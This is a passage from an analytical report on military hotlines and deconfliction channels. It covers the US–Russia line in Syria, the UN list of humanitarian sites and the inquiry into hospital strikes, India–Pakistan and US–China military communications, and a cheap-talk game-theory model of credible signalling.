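The Americans were more polite about this in public. After several such strikes in September, the coalition's spokesman talked about preventing "accidental targeting". Townsend told Reuters in August, after receiving Zarudnitsky's ultimatum, that the Russians had been "nothing but professional, cordial and disciplined". Hamilton recalls that Russian threats and lies regularly baffled American commanders. Both accounts may be accurate, since an officer can deliver a threat courteously, but a general who wants the other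 side to keep answering his calls also has reason to praise its conduct.

American officers also sent threats. Brett McGurk, the American envoy to the coalition, later summed up the message about the Euphrates as "If you cross that river, we'll kill you." In September, Russian jets bombed a position where Russia knew coalition advisers were working alongside the SDF, and calls on the line failed to stop the attack. The Americans then warned that any strike on the SDF might lead to direct combat between the United States and Russia.

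The other side did not find the Americans wholly reliable either. The United States had promised not to support attacks on Assad's forces by the opposition fighters inside the agreed 55-kilometre zone around al-Tanf. Some of those fighters used the zone as a refuge and a base for attacks anyway. An American official told the researcher Sam Heller that the Syrian government "probably sees us as duplicitous and liars".

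### An agreement that nobody approved

The Euphrates had become the main dividing line between the two sides' ground forces. The Russians and Assad's army were to stay west of it and the Americans and the SDF east of it, except at al-Tanf and in one other area where American forces had been earlier. In the summer of 2017 Colonel General Sergei Surovikin, who had replaced Zarudnitsky, asked Townsend for an exclusive zone of operations east of the river, 30 kilometres deep and 130 wide. He said that Russian special forces were already there and that the Americans should keep away. Townsend acknowledged the Russian plan to retake Deir ez-Zor from Islamic State but ignored the request.

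By mid-September the situation was dangerous enough for the two sides to meet in person, at the Jordanian army's headquarters in Amman. Russian and Syrian government troops had crossed the Euphrates the night before, so any new dividing line would have to account for them. After a long day of bad-tempered talks, the delegations agreed that the troops could stay, but only within a few square kilometres along the bank.

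They met again a few weeks later to settle the rest of the line, down to the Iraqi border. The Americans wanted to fly west of the river near al-Mayadin, a town where they thought Islamic State's leaders were hiding. The Russians wanted to fly east of it to protect their men on the far bank. They agreed that either side could fly across if it gave notice first. The Russians then asked the American interpreters to translate the agreement into Russian so they could send it to Moscow. The interpreters worked late into the night, and the next morning the Russian delegates, visibly hungover, barely looked at the text before accepting it.

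Neither capital approved the agreement while Hamilton was there. Government lawyers in Washington objected to a few words. The Russian headquarters never mentioned the agreement again, so it is unclear what happened in Moscow. Hamilton writes that both sides still generally respected it as they fought their way to the border. The delegates had agreed on terms that their own forces could use immediately. Each army wanted to finish off Islamic State in its own area without running into the other, and the river was a line everyone could see.

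The agreement held less well in the air. According to the coalition, Russian and Syrian aircraft still flew east of the river six to eight times a day at the end of 2017, about a tenth of all flights. A Russian attack aircraft nearly collided with an American F-22. The coalition's spokesman said that pilots found it increasingly hard to tell whether the Russians were testing them or making mistakes, and that he worried most that a pilot would shoot down a Russian aircraft by accident.

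### The battle of February 2018

On 7 February 2018 more than 500 men attacked an outpost at a former gas plant in Deir ez-Zor province, where American special forces were stationed with the SDF. The attackers were Syrian soldiers, militiamen and Russians working for Wagner, a private military company controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to Hamilton, they set out from the small area east of the river that the Amman talks had left to the Russians.

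The Americans warned the Russian headquarters repeatedly that they would defend the outpost. The Russian officers replied that they had no connection with the attackers, and further calls during the fighting achieved nothing. James Mattis, the US defence secretary, told Dunford that he wanted the attacking force "to be annihilated". American fire killed or wounded hundreds of the attackers. The Russian military disowned the attack and did not respond.

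It remains unclear whether the Russian officers were lying, and Weiss and Ng think the public evidence cannot settle the question. American intelligence had reportedly intercepted messages in which Prigozhin told officials that a Russian minister had approved the attack. But Russian press reports described a feud between Prigozhin and the defence ministry over state contracts. If those reports were right, the officers on the telephone may have had no control over Wagner's men and little wish to help them.

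The Russian officers said that the attackers were not theirs. Whether or not this was true, it gave up any claim to protect them, so the Americans could bomb them without attacking the Russian state. The line did not protect the men in the column, but it probably helped keep the two governments from fighting each other. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, later told Congress that the line "remains an effective way to de-conflict our forces", according to Code and Dagger's *US, Russia Still Talking on De-Conflicting Line After Deadly Mercenary Debacle*.

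The Russians used it for another threat that September, warning that they and Assad's forces were about to attack militants inside the zone around al-Tanf. The Americans took the warning seriously enough that US Marines were holding live-fire exercises there within days.

### After Assad

The line stayed open after the fall of the government that Russia had intervened to save. Meduza's *Pentagon says it used military hotline with Russia* (2024) reported that on 2 December 2024, as rebels advanced, the Pentagon said the coalition's commander had used the line because American and Russian forces were operating fairly close together. Assad fell days later. A Pentagon spokesperson, Sabrina Singh, then said she knew of no further use of the line, but that it "remains always open". The Americans had no official channel to the rebels who had just taken Damascus, and passed messages through other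 groups.

Since then both sides have lost most of their reasons to use the line. The United States began withdrawing its troops in April 2025, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). It handed over its last major base on 16 April 2026, according to CSIS's *The United States Withdraws from Syria*. On 9 August 2026 Russia and the new Syrian government agreed to turn Russia's military sites into joint training centres, according to Arab News' *Syria, Russia reach deal to transfer civilian sites, convert military bases* (2026). Neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have announced that the line has closed.

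Israel and Turkey now also need a military deconfliction channel in Syria. On 18 August 2026 Israeli aircraft bombed a Syrian air base near the Turkish border without warning Turkey. The American envoy Tom Barrack said the Turks saw warplanes heading towards their territory and could reasonably have prepared a response. He added that the United States was working on a deconfliction mechanism for Israel, Turkey and Syria (Azhari, 2026, *US working on deconfliction mechanism among Turkey, Israel and Syria*).

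### The United Nations list

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, set up its own channel in 2014. Aid organisations that wanted to take part sent it the coordinates of their hospitals, clinics and other sites. OCHA passed these to the American-led coalition, Russia and Turkey. *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, a teaching case by Hamza published by the Red Cross, reproduces much of the UN inquiry that later examined how the channel worked.

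OCHA forwarded the coordinates as it received them, without checking them. It did not send them to the Syrian government, because it expected Russia to do that, and the inquiry could not establish whether Russia ever did. It also did not send them to the armed opposition. It normally asked recipients to acknowledge each message but did not insist on an answer. The written procedure did not cover what should happen if somebody bombed a listed site.

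Aid workers had reason to worry about who was reading the list of hospital coordinates. In July 2019 the Syrian government wrote to the Security Council that terrorists had taken over every health facility in Idlib, the last province in rebel hands, and that none of the facilities still counted as civilian. It described 119 hospitals there as legitimate targets. An air force that took this view could use the list to choose targets. That month Mark Lowcock, the head of OCHA, told the Security Council that he had asked Russia what it did with the coordinates and had received no answer, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

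By then dozens of hospitals in the north-west had been attacked. According to Pro Justice, on 30 July ten countries, including Britain, France and the United States, formally asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, why nobody had investigated 14 incidents. Two days later he announced an inquiry into seven of them.

### What the inquiry found

The inquiry's board, led by a retired Nigerian general, could not visit any of the sites because the Syrian government did not answer its requests. It worked from satellite images, witnesses and information from aid groups. It dropped one of the seven cases, a hospital that was neither on the list nor supported by the UN. Hamza's extracts show who had received the coordinates in four of the others:

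| Site | Date of attack (2019) | OCHA sent the coordinates to | Who the board thought responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre | 3 May | Russia | Syrian government, "highly probable" |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre | 7 May | Russia | Syrian government and its allies, "plausible" |
| Nayrab refugee camp | 14 May | The coalition and Turkey | Armed opposition or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, "probable" |
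| Ariha child protection centre | 28 July | Russia | Syrian government and/or its allies, "highly probable" |

The board found that the coordinates of the three centres were accurate. At Rakaya, two barrel bombs fell on the village on 1 May, one about 100 metres from the health centre. Two days later, an explosion 15 metres away put the centre out of service. At Ariha, an air strike landed about 50 metres from the building on a Saturday, when it was empty, and another hit within three metres the next morning. The board received no evidence that fighters were using these buildings. It also considered it highly probable that the government or its allies had struck a school and the surgical hospital at Kafr Nobol, according to The Moscow Times' *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia for Syria Hospital Attacks* (2020) and UN News (2020).

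Eleven people died at Nayrab, five of them children. The camp lay in government territory, and the opposition forces who probably fired on it had not received the list. They therefore can't be blamed for misusing it, but they had also received no warning.

None of this proves that anyone used the list to choose targets. Physicians for Human Rights documented 595 attacks on at least 350 health facilities in Syria between March 2011 and February 2020. Some came before the list existed, so attackers had other ways of finding hospitals. Showing that the list made matters worse would require comparing how often listed and unlisted hospitals in the same area were attacked, which the inquiry did not do. The evidence does show that giving Russia accurate coordinates months ahead failed to protect the three centres. Either the warning never reached the Syrian pilots because Russia did not pass it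 on, or they bombed the centres despite it.

Russia had called the accusations "a lie", according to The Garden Island, and the board's summary avoids directly blaming Russia for any of the attacks. Levant News' *UN refrains from directly blaming Russia for Syria hospital attacks* mentions a less cautious New York Times investigation in 2019, which relied on recordings of Russian pilots and whose findings Moscow denied.

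Critics objected to the summary for opposite reasons. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* argued that the board had let the UN off lightly. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect complained that the board had shifted blame from the attackers to OCHA by dwelling on defects in the list. In the case of the three centres, the second criticism is stronger. OCHA's procedures were poor, but they had produced the right coordinates for those centres, and OCHA had sent them to the government most able to restrain the attackers.

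### Why Russia left

Russia told OCHA on 23 June 2020 that it was leaving the arrangement, eleven weeks after Guterres published the summary. According to TASS's *Some UN deconfliction system's facilities in Syria used by terrorists*, Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council that the arrangement was voluntary, that Russian checks had repeatedly found terrorists using listed sites as headquarters, and that OCHA should deal directly with the Syrian authorities.

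Parts of Nebenzia's criticism were fair. OCHA did not check what aid groups sent it, and the board had itself recommended notifying Damascus directly unless an aid group objected for security reasons. But the board found nothing to support his main charge in the cases of the centres at Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha.

Louis Charbonneau of Human Rights Watch suggested a different motive in RNZ's *Russia quits UN system aimed at protecting hospitals, aid in Syria* (2020), saying that if Russia thought leaving would help it escape accountability for war crimes, it was wrong. The timing gives this some support, because since September 2019 OCHA had been giving each notice a reference number and asking every recipient to confirm that it had arrived. An air force that has received a hospital's coordinates cannot easily claim afterwards that it did not know the building was a hospital. Staying in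 the system had therefore become riskier for any government whose aircraft, or whose ally's aircraft, might hit a listed site.

In the same week an American military spokesperson said that nothing had changed on the military line.

### Who could hit back

Russian officers had far more to fear from ignoring an American aircraft than from ignoring a hospital. If they misled the Americans about a flight, they might lose a pilot or start a fight with a stronger air force. Hospital staff could not retaliate for a bombing, and the UN could only investigate. Its investigation took eight months and did not directly blame Russia.

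The same difference shows within the military line, where Russian restraint on the whole followed the likely American response quite closely. Zarudnitsky backed down when Townsend made it clear that American troops would fight for al-Tanf. The Russians were bolder with the SDF, whom the Americans might or might not defend, and kept shelling the ground in front of SDF troops after the Americans asked them to stop. The pattern isn't perfect, since the Russians also sent jets to bomb a position where they knew there were coalition advisers.

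The information shared through the humanitarian channel was also easier to exploit. A hospital stays in the same place for years, while an aircraft's position is out of date within minutes. Neither air force wanted to shoot the other down, and because both had aircraft in the air, each gave away about as much as it learned. Aid groups gave away hospital locations and got nothing comparable in return, and the Syrian government, which might receive those locations through Russia, openly regarded such places as targets.

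Russian officers controlled their own aircraft but could not always restrain Assad's forces, which also explains part of the contrast between the two channels. In May 2017 the Americans asked Russia to turn back a column of Syrian government vehicles that had entered the zone around al-Tanf. The column kept advancing, and the coalition bombed it. The UN also depended on Russia to restrain Syrian pilots, but it had no aircraft to send when that failed.

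The inquiry's proposals would have improved the list but left most of these problems unsolved. Under the proposals, OCHA would notify every party, including the opposition, press each to acknowledge the notice, and rename the scheme a "notification mechanism" so that aid groups would stop mistaking it for protection. Guterres later appointed a panel under Jan Egeland, a former head of UN humanitarian affairs, to advise on strengthening the mechanism, according to UN Geneva (2021). Better procedures would have helped at Nayrab, where nobody had told the probable attackers about the camp, but Russia had already held the correct coordinates for Rakaya for more than three months.

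## Two military telephone lines: India–Pakistan answered, US–China unanswered

American and Russian officers in Syria spoke ten or more times a day because their aircraft flew in the same small, crowded airspace. Most rivals have less urgent reasons to talk, but India and Pakistan have held a weekly call between their army headquarters for about 35 years, and in May 2025 they used the same line to stop four days of air strikes. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Chinese officials have taken some American calls but have tended to refuse contact after an incident, when American officials most wanted to talk.

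### A call every Tuesday

The Indian–Pakistani line connects the two directors general of military operations, who run day-to-day operations at each army's headquarters. Kanwal, an Indian defence analyst, dates it to December 1971, when the two countries fought the war that created Bangladesh. They have since added links between the prime ministers, for counter-terrorism, and for reducing nuclear risks (Singh 2014).

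According to Kanwal, the two officers began speaking weekly only after two scares. In the winter of 1986–87, India held an enormous exercise called Brasstacks near the border, and Pakistan feared it was cover for an invasion. In 1990, Washington thought war over Kashmir was likely enough that it sent Robert Gates, then the deputy national security adviser, to both capitals. According to *The All-Weather Hotline*, an article in the Indian magazine *Open*, the call takes place at 10 a.m. on Tuesdays, and the two sides have kept to it through every rise in tension.

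Most traffic on the India–Pakistan line is routine. Officers exchange notes about activity along the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024). Soldiers on both sides watch that boundary, so they would quickly notice a false statement about it. The line also helped on 23 October 2011, when an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani-held territory. Pakistani forces made it land and released it the same day. They had the crew and the aircraft, so they could check whether India's explanation, that the pilot had lost his way, was plausible.

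The officers have also carried out decisions that politicians had already made. The Institute for Security and Technology says they used the line to arrange a Pakistani withdrawal from Indian territory, apparently at the end of the Kargil war of 1999. In February 2021 they announced that both armies would stop firing along the Line of Control from midnight on the 24th. *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025), from CLAWS, an Indian army research centre, quotes their joint statement, in which they promised "strict observance of all agreements".

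Few people expected much from the 2021 ceasefire. Khan (2002), a Pakistani colonel who wanted such measures to work, had written in *Pakistan and India* of their "pathetic history" in South Asia. The Indian commentator Sushant Sareen found it "quite befuddling" that anyone had hopes for the new ceasefire when earlier ones had failed. But the United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2024) found that it had lasted much longer than the ceasefires of 2013 and 2018. The telephone line existed throughout, so it cannot explain why this ceasefire lasted and the earlier two did not. The two governments presumably wanted quiet more in 2021 than they had before.

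### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack. Two weeks later India began air strikes. The two directors general, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai of India and Major General Kashif Abdullah of Pakistan, exchanged their messages between the attacks:

| Time (Indian) | Strikes | Messages |
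|---|---|---|
| Early 7 May | India hits what it calls terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir | India explains the strikes to Pakistan's director general, who refuses to talk |
| Night of 7–8 May | By India's account, Pakistan sends drones and missiles against military targets in 15 places | |
| 8 May | India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars | |
| Early 10 May | India bombs Pakistani air bases; Pakistan attacks Indian bases | Abdullah asks over the hotline whether Ghai is willing to talk |
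| 10 May, 3.35 p.m. | | Ghai and Abdullah agree to stop |
| 10 May, 5 p.m. | Firing and air intrusions are due to end | |
| Night of 10 May | India accuses Pakistan of breaking the agreement | |
| 11 May | | India complains over the hotline and threatens to retaliate |

India's first message failed. The Indian government had publicly described its strikes of 7 May as measured, noted that they spared Pakistan's military installations, and said it would respond to any attack on India's own, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Pakistan's Bid to Escalate Negated* (2025). Ghai later said that India had also told the Pakistani director general why it felt compelled to strike, and that the Pakistani side had "brusquely turned down" the approach, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Did Attempt To Communicate In Immediate Wake Of Operation Sindoor'* (2025).

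Pakistan's army had reason to refuse even if it did not think India was lying. It could see which sites India had hit, but India's assurance about its intentions was weak evidence, because India would have wanted Pakistan to hold back whether or not it planned further strikes. More fundamentally, Pakistan's commanders meant to retaliate before they discussed anything. Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the army's spokesman, said on 11 May that India had asked to talk after its first strikes, and that Pakistan had replied that it would do so once it had given the response the attack deserved.

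The message also drew criticism in India. Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, accused the foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, of telling Pakistan about the attack at its start. The government answered that it had informed Pakistan only after the first strikes. A government that expects such accusations has a reason to warn its enemy late or not at all.

The weekly Tuesday call played no part, because the fighting began on a Wednesday and ended on a Saturday. Open's claim that the two armies have never let the ritual lapse may be right, but May 2025 did not test it. Years of these calls had, however, provided a working line and two staffs who knew how to use it. On the morning of 10 May, Ghai was in a meeting about the previous night's attacks when Abdullah sent a message asking about Ghai's "willingness to communicate", as quoted in NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak'*. Ghai recalled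 that "it was decided" that he would speak to Abdullah, which suggests that he had to ask someone above him. The two men still spoke and set a time for the ceasefire that day.

Each side could soon check whether the other was keeping to the ceasefire. A naval officer told reporters that evening that India's armed forces had orders to stop all activity on land, at sea and in the air, according to the Consulate General of India in Hong Kong's *Transcript of Special briefing by MOD on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025). Within hours India was accusing Pakistan of violations. In a hotline message the next day, Ghai complained of them and promised to respond "fiercely and punitively" to any more, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). India used the line to hold Pakistan to the ceasefire, partly through threats, and did not abandon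 either the ceasefire or the line over the violations. The two officers spoke again on 12 May and agreed to consider reducing the troops they had sent to the border.

### Who ended the fighting?

President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire on social media shortly after it was due to begin, and said the United States had mediated it during a long night of talks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he and Vice President J. D. Vance had spent two days speaking to the leaders of both countries. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, publicly thanked Trump.

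India denies that anyone mediated. It says the two armies settled the matter directly and that Pakistan asked first. Ghai said the firing stopped after Abdullah "proposed that we cease hostilities". IANS's *Pakistan proposed military pause, reveals India* presented this remark as proof of Pakistani duplicity, given the violations that followed. Open's *IAF pounding of air bases, command and military infra* (2025) gives the usual Indian explanation for Pakistan's request, that India's air force had hit 11 air bases and radars, some of them near Islamabad and Rawalpindi.

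Chaudhry contradicted the Indian version, saying "Pakistan never requested a ceasefire" at a briefing reported in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan never requested ceasefire* (2025). He said Pakistan had retaliated on 10 May and then responded to the request India had already made and to appeals from foreign governments.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both armies agree that India got in touch after its first strikes and that Pakistan refused to talk then. Chaudhry denied that Abdullah's message of 10 May amounted to asking for terms, but not that it was sent. Each army wanted its public to believe that the other had given in, and a bare request to talk is compatible with both claims.

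The American role is harder to judge, but the Indian government has confirmed part of it. Jaishankar later said that Rubio had telephoned him on the morning of 10 May to say the Pakistanis were ready to talk. He also said in a Dutch interview that India had told every foreign government that if Pakistan wanted to stop, its general had to ring India's general and say so. If that is accurate, the American calls helped bring Pakistan to the telephone, or at least let India know that a call was coming, but they could not replace the hotline. Abdullah's statement over the hotline came from the headquarters that gave Pakistan's army its orders, whereas a promise relayed through Washington might have reflected what Rubio hoped Pakistan would do.

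The air strikes and the American pressure came within hours of each other, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. There is little reason to think the line by itself made either side want to stop, since it was also working on 7 May, when Pakistan would not talk.

### The 1998 maritime agreement

American and Chinese forces meet mainly at sea and in the air off the Chinese coast. On 19 January 1998 the two countries' defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which copied much of the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Delegations meet every year, alternating between the two countries, and keep their discussions private. The Americans did not want "incidents at sea" in the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War, according to a late 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article by someone who had advised the American delegation.

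The 1998 agreement had no system of signals between ships. In April 2014, 21 western Pacific navies filled that gap by endorsing a shared code at Qingdao. That November the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on safe behaviour that included the 1972 text's ban on simulated attacks. In September 2015 the two sides added rules for encounters between aircraft.

By then they had nearly everything on paper that the American and Soviet navies had, but dangerous encounters continued. The Naval Institute article gives several reasons. The United States mainly wants the rules to protect crews in international waters. China also wants to keep foreign forces away from its coast, and it claims more control over the waters within 200 nautical miles than the United States accepts. The two navies therefore disagree about whether American ships should be there at all, and rules about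 safe distances can't settle that disagreement.

These exchanges have also become less private. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the 1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. Today each side is more likely to learn of an incident from a video the other has posted online, and an admiral who then admits fault does so publicly.

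The article's third reason is that the agreements with China bind only the two defence ministries, whereas Warner and Gorshkov signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their governments. Party leaders in Beijing have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contacts that it had agreed to, usually over Taiwan. Politics also delayed a Soviet review in 1985, when the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, postponed it for six months after a Soviet sentry killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, in East Germany. The review then took place, and the next one followed as usual.

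Some Americans have opposed a stronger agreement. Pedrozo argued that a treaty like that of 1972 would raise the Chinese navy's standing by treating it as the American navy's equal, and might win it a larger share of the defence budget. He added that much of the harassment comes from coastguard ships, fishing boats and small cargo vessels, which a treaty between navies would not cover. The second objection is serious, since a Chinese admiral can truthfully say that a trawler is not under his command. The first is weaker, because China's navy has grown very quickly without a treaty.

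### Calls that nobody took

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island, where Chinese forces detained its crew of 24. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, called his Chinese contacts and got no reply for about 12 hours. Each government blamed the other's pilot, and China held the crew for 11 days.

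The United States and China agreed in February 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. One side has to request a call and the other has to accept before anyone speaks, so the link is not a hotline as this report uses the word. In 2015 they added a procedure for using the link to notify each other of a military crisis.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. China then cancelled talks between regional commanders and between defence officials, as well as the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. The maritime meetings were meant to prevent accidents, and China stopped them just as it was sending more ships and aircraft around Taiwan.

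On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for spying, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. That June China also turned down a meeting between Austin and Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2018. Austin called the refusal "unfortunate" (Yamaguchi, 2023, *US defense secretary calls China's refusal to meet unfortunate*).

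Contacts resumed after President Xi Jinping promised President Joe Biden in November 2023 to reopen them. The two countries' defence chiefs spoke the following April (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). Seven months later, China's defence minister declined to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

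Chinese generals have answered at other times. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he spoke to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021 because American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack. He said he assured Li that none was coming. The Chinese requested the second call on 31 December, and it took place eight days later, on 8 January. That was soon enough to ease a general worry, but it would be too slow after a missile had gone astray.

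In the two best-known failures, the Americans called after the collision and after the shootdown. China was refusing to discuss the event at all, or to discuss it so soon. These cases do not show that Chinese officers would ignore a warning about an accident still in progress, but they give American officers little reason to be confident that anyone would answer.

### The Chinese objection

Chinese officials have a reason to be wary of safety lines even if they want to prevent accidents. The encounters that worry Washington mostly happen near China, where American ships and aircraft go to gather intelligence, and a line that makes this surveillance safer may encourage more of it. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, reporters and delegates asked Li Shangfu about dangerous encounters. He answered that the best way to prevent them was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from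 the waters and airspace around China.

A simple calculation shows why the two governments can disagree. Suppose that American aircraft make n surveillance flights near China each year. Let s be the harm that Beijing sees in a flight even when nothing goes wrong, p the chance that it ends in an accident, and h the harm that an accident does to China. The yearly cost to China is then

n(s + ph).

A good safety line lowers the chance of an accident, p, but it may also raise the number of flights, n. If s is ten times ph, halving p reduces the harm each flight does to China by less than 5 per cent. If the Americans then fly 5 per cent more often, China is slightly worse off than before. The United States gains from the flights and loses only from the accidents, so it benefits when flights become safer.

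The argument is coherent, but it needs evidence that a line would lead to more flights, or that silence leads to fewer. The United States flew these missions before 1998 and continued them after the 2001 collision and after China cut off contacts in 2022. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions in two years, more than in the previous decade. Those figures come from one side and count Chinese interceptions, not American flights, but the interceptions could only happen because the flights continued. If Beijing hoped the risk of an accident would keep the Americans away, there is little sign that it did.

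China can also refuse a call to show anger. A refusal is better evidence of that anger than a written protest, because China gives up a chance to learn what the Americans are planning and slightly raises the risk of an accident. After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said that the United States had failed to create the proper atmosphere for a conversation. On this view, accepting the call would have signalled to Washington that it could shoot down a Chinese aircraft and carry on as normal.

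An American officer whose call goes unanswered can't tell whether the Chinese leadership is showing its displeasure, has not yet decided what to say, or is preparing to act. The meaning of the silence may be clear enough three days after a balloon has fallen into the sea, but in the first hour after a collision it could easily be mistaken for something worse. A government that ignores calls to punish its rival also cannot keep the line as a protected channel, because accidents are most dangerous during the quarrels that prompt such punishment.

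Some Chinese specialists are dissatisfied with this situation. CSIS's *Don't Blink* cites the Chinese scholar Zhang Tuosheng, who argues that the lack of ways to manage a crisis makes military conflict more likely. It also cites the American Michael Swaine, who points out that experts from the two countries have agreed on many possible mechanisms in unofficial talks, but their governments have adopted few of them.

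### Who is allowed to answer

Even a Chinese officer who wants to answer may have to wait for permission. A senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute told Semafor (*UK and China hold rare meeting of defense chiefs*) that everything the Chinese military says, at any level, has to be approved "up the chain in Beijing". For this reason, the fellow thought a proposed line between the American command in the Pacific and the Chinese command responsible for Taiwan would be only a limited step, though a positive one.

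China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party and answer to its Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defence minister deals with foreign militaries but does not command the forces, unlike the American defence secretary, who does so under the president. So when Austin asked to speak to Wei Fenghe, he was calling a minister who could not give orders to a Chinese pilot and would have needed instructions before saying anything new.

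The approval takes longest just after an accident. Local commanders report upwards, perhaps in a way that protects themselves, and the leaders must decide which version of events to accept. Until then, an officer who answers the telephone may say something that the party later contradicts, so saying nothing is safest for him personally.

This need for approval explains delay better than it explains refusal. Ghai also appears to have needed permission in May 2025, and he had it within hours. The call was familiar to him because his office spoke to its Pakistani counterpart every week, and his government wanted the conversation. Chinese officers have no weekly call with the Americans. And if China's leaders have decided not to answer, a faster approval procedure won't change that.

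### The memorandum promised in September 2026

Relations between the two militaries have improved since late 2025. After meeting China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia that autumn, his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, said they had agreed to set up military channels to prevent incidents from escalating. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, a Pentagon official responsible for China, said at the Chinese embassy in Washington that communication was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Smith was speaking at a party for the Chinese army's 99th anniversary, where a guest would be expected to speak favourably, but the calendar of meetings supports his claim.

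By September, officials were discussing better military channels ahead of Xi's visit to Washington, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). The visit ended on 25 September with a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The memorandum concerns the armed forces and is separate from the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on at the same summit.

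A working group on crisis communication then met for the fourth time, in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras led the American side and Senior Colonel Wang Wei the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate "expediently and effectively", according to the American summary in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). On 13 November Chen Xi, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said the meeting had dealt with avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, but neither side mentioned a signature.

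Two days later the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the negotiators were trying to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing them down. The report rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, Washington was taking too long to agree on an answer, which is the usual American complaint about Beijing.

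The presidents met on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions an action plan for the relationship but no military memorandum. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that, at the three-way summit with Russia the same day, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms to be established. This seems inconsistent with his having just secured one.

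Meanwhile the older arrangement was working. Delegations under the 1998 agreement met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules and exchanged ideas for the 2027 meeting, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Neither government had announced signing the new memorandum when those talks closed, so it was probably still unsigned. Its text is not public. China refused Austin's call in February 2023 even though the two sides had had a procedure for notifying each other of a crisis for more than seven years, so a new document will help only if it changes who may answer or how willing Beijing is to let them.

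## Why some narrow channels stayed believable and others did not

The warnings that Russian officers gave before shelling near the Euphrates in 2017 were accurate about the location but probably not about the reason. Two models from game theory help explain this difference, which the general level of trust between the two sides cannot. In the first, whether a single message is believable depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. The second covers rivals who expect to talk again, where it depends on what a liar would lose.

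### How much a biased sender can say

The formal study of cheap talk began with Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They analysed a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects both. They found that when the two parties' interests differ, the sender in effect divides the range of possible truths into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such bands exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

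In the simplest example, the truth is a number t between 0 and 1, and the receiver at first thinks every value is equally likely. The receiver chooses an action y and wants it to equal t. The sender wants y to equal t + b, where b measures how far their interests diverge. Each side's loss is the squared distance between y and the value it wants, so the receiver loses (y − t)² and the sender loses (y − t − b)².

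Suppose two rival air forces share a stretch of sky, and the sender's aircraft need a fraction t of it tonight. The receiver wants to keep out of exactly that fraction. The sender wants slightly more room than it needs, an extra fraction b = 0.02. Far too much room would hurt the sender, because the other side's aircraft would crowd into the corridors that both sides use to get home.

Exact figures can't work even here. If the receiver took them at face value, the sender would add 0.02 to every one, and the receiver would learn to discount them. Bands work better, because a sender who wants to exaggerate has to jump to the next band. With b = 0.02 the sender can use five of them:

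| Message | True need lies between | Receiver clears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 and 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.16 and 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.64 and 1 | 0.82 |

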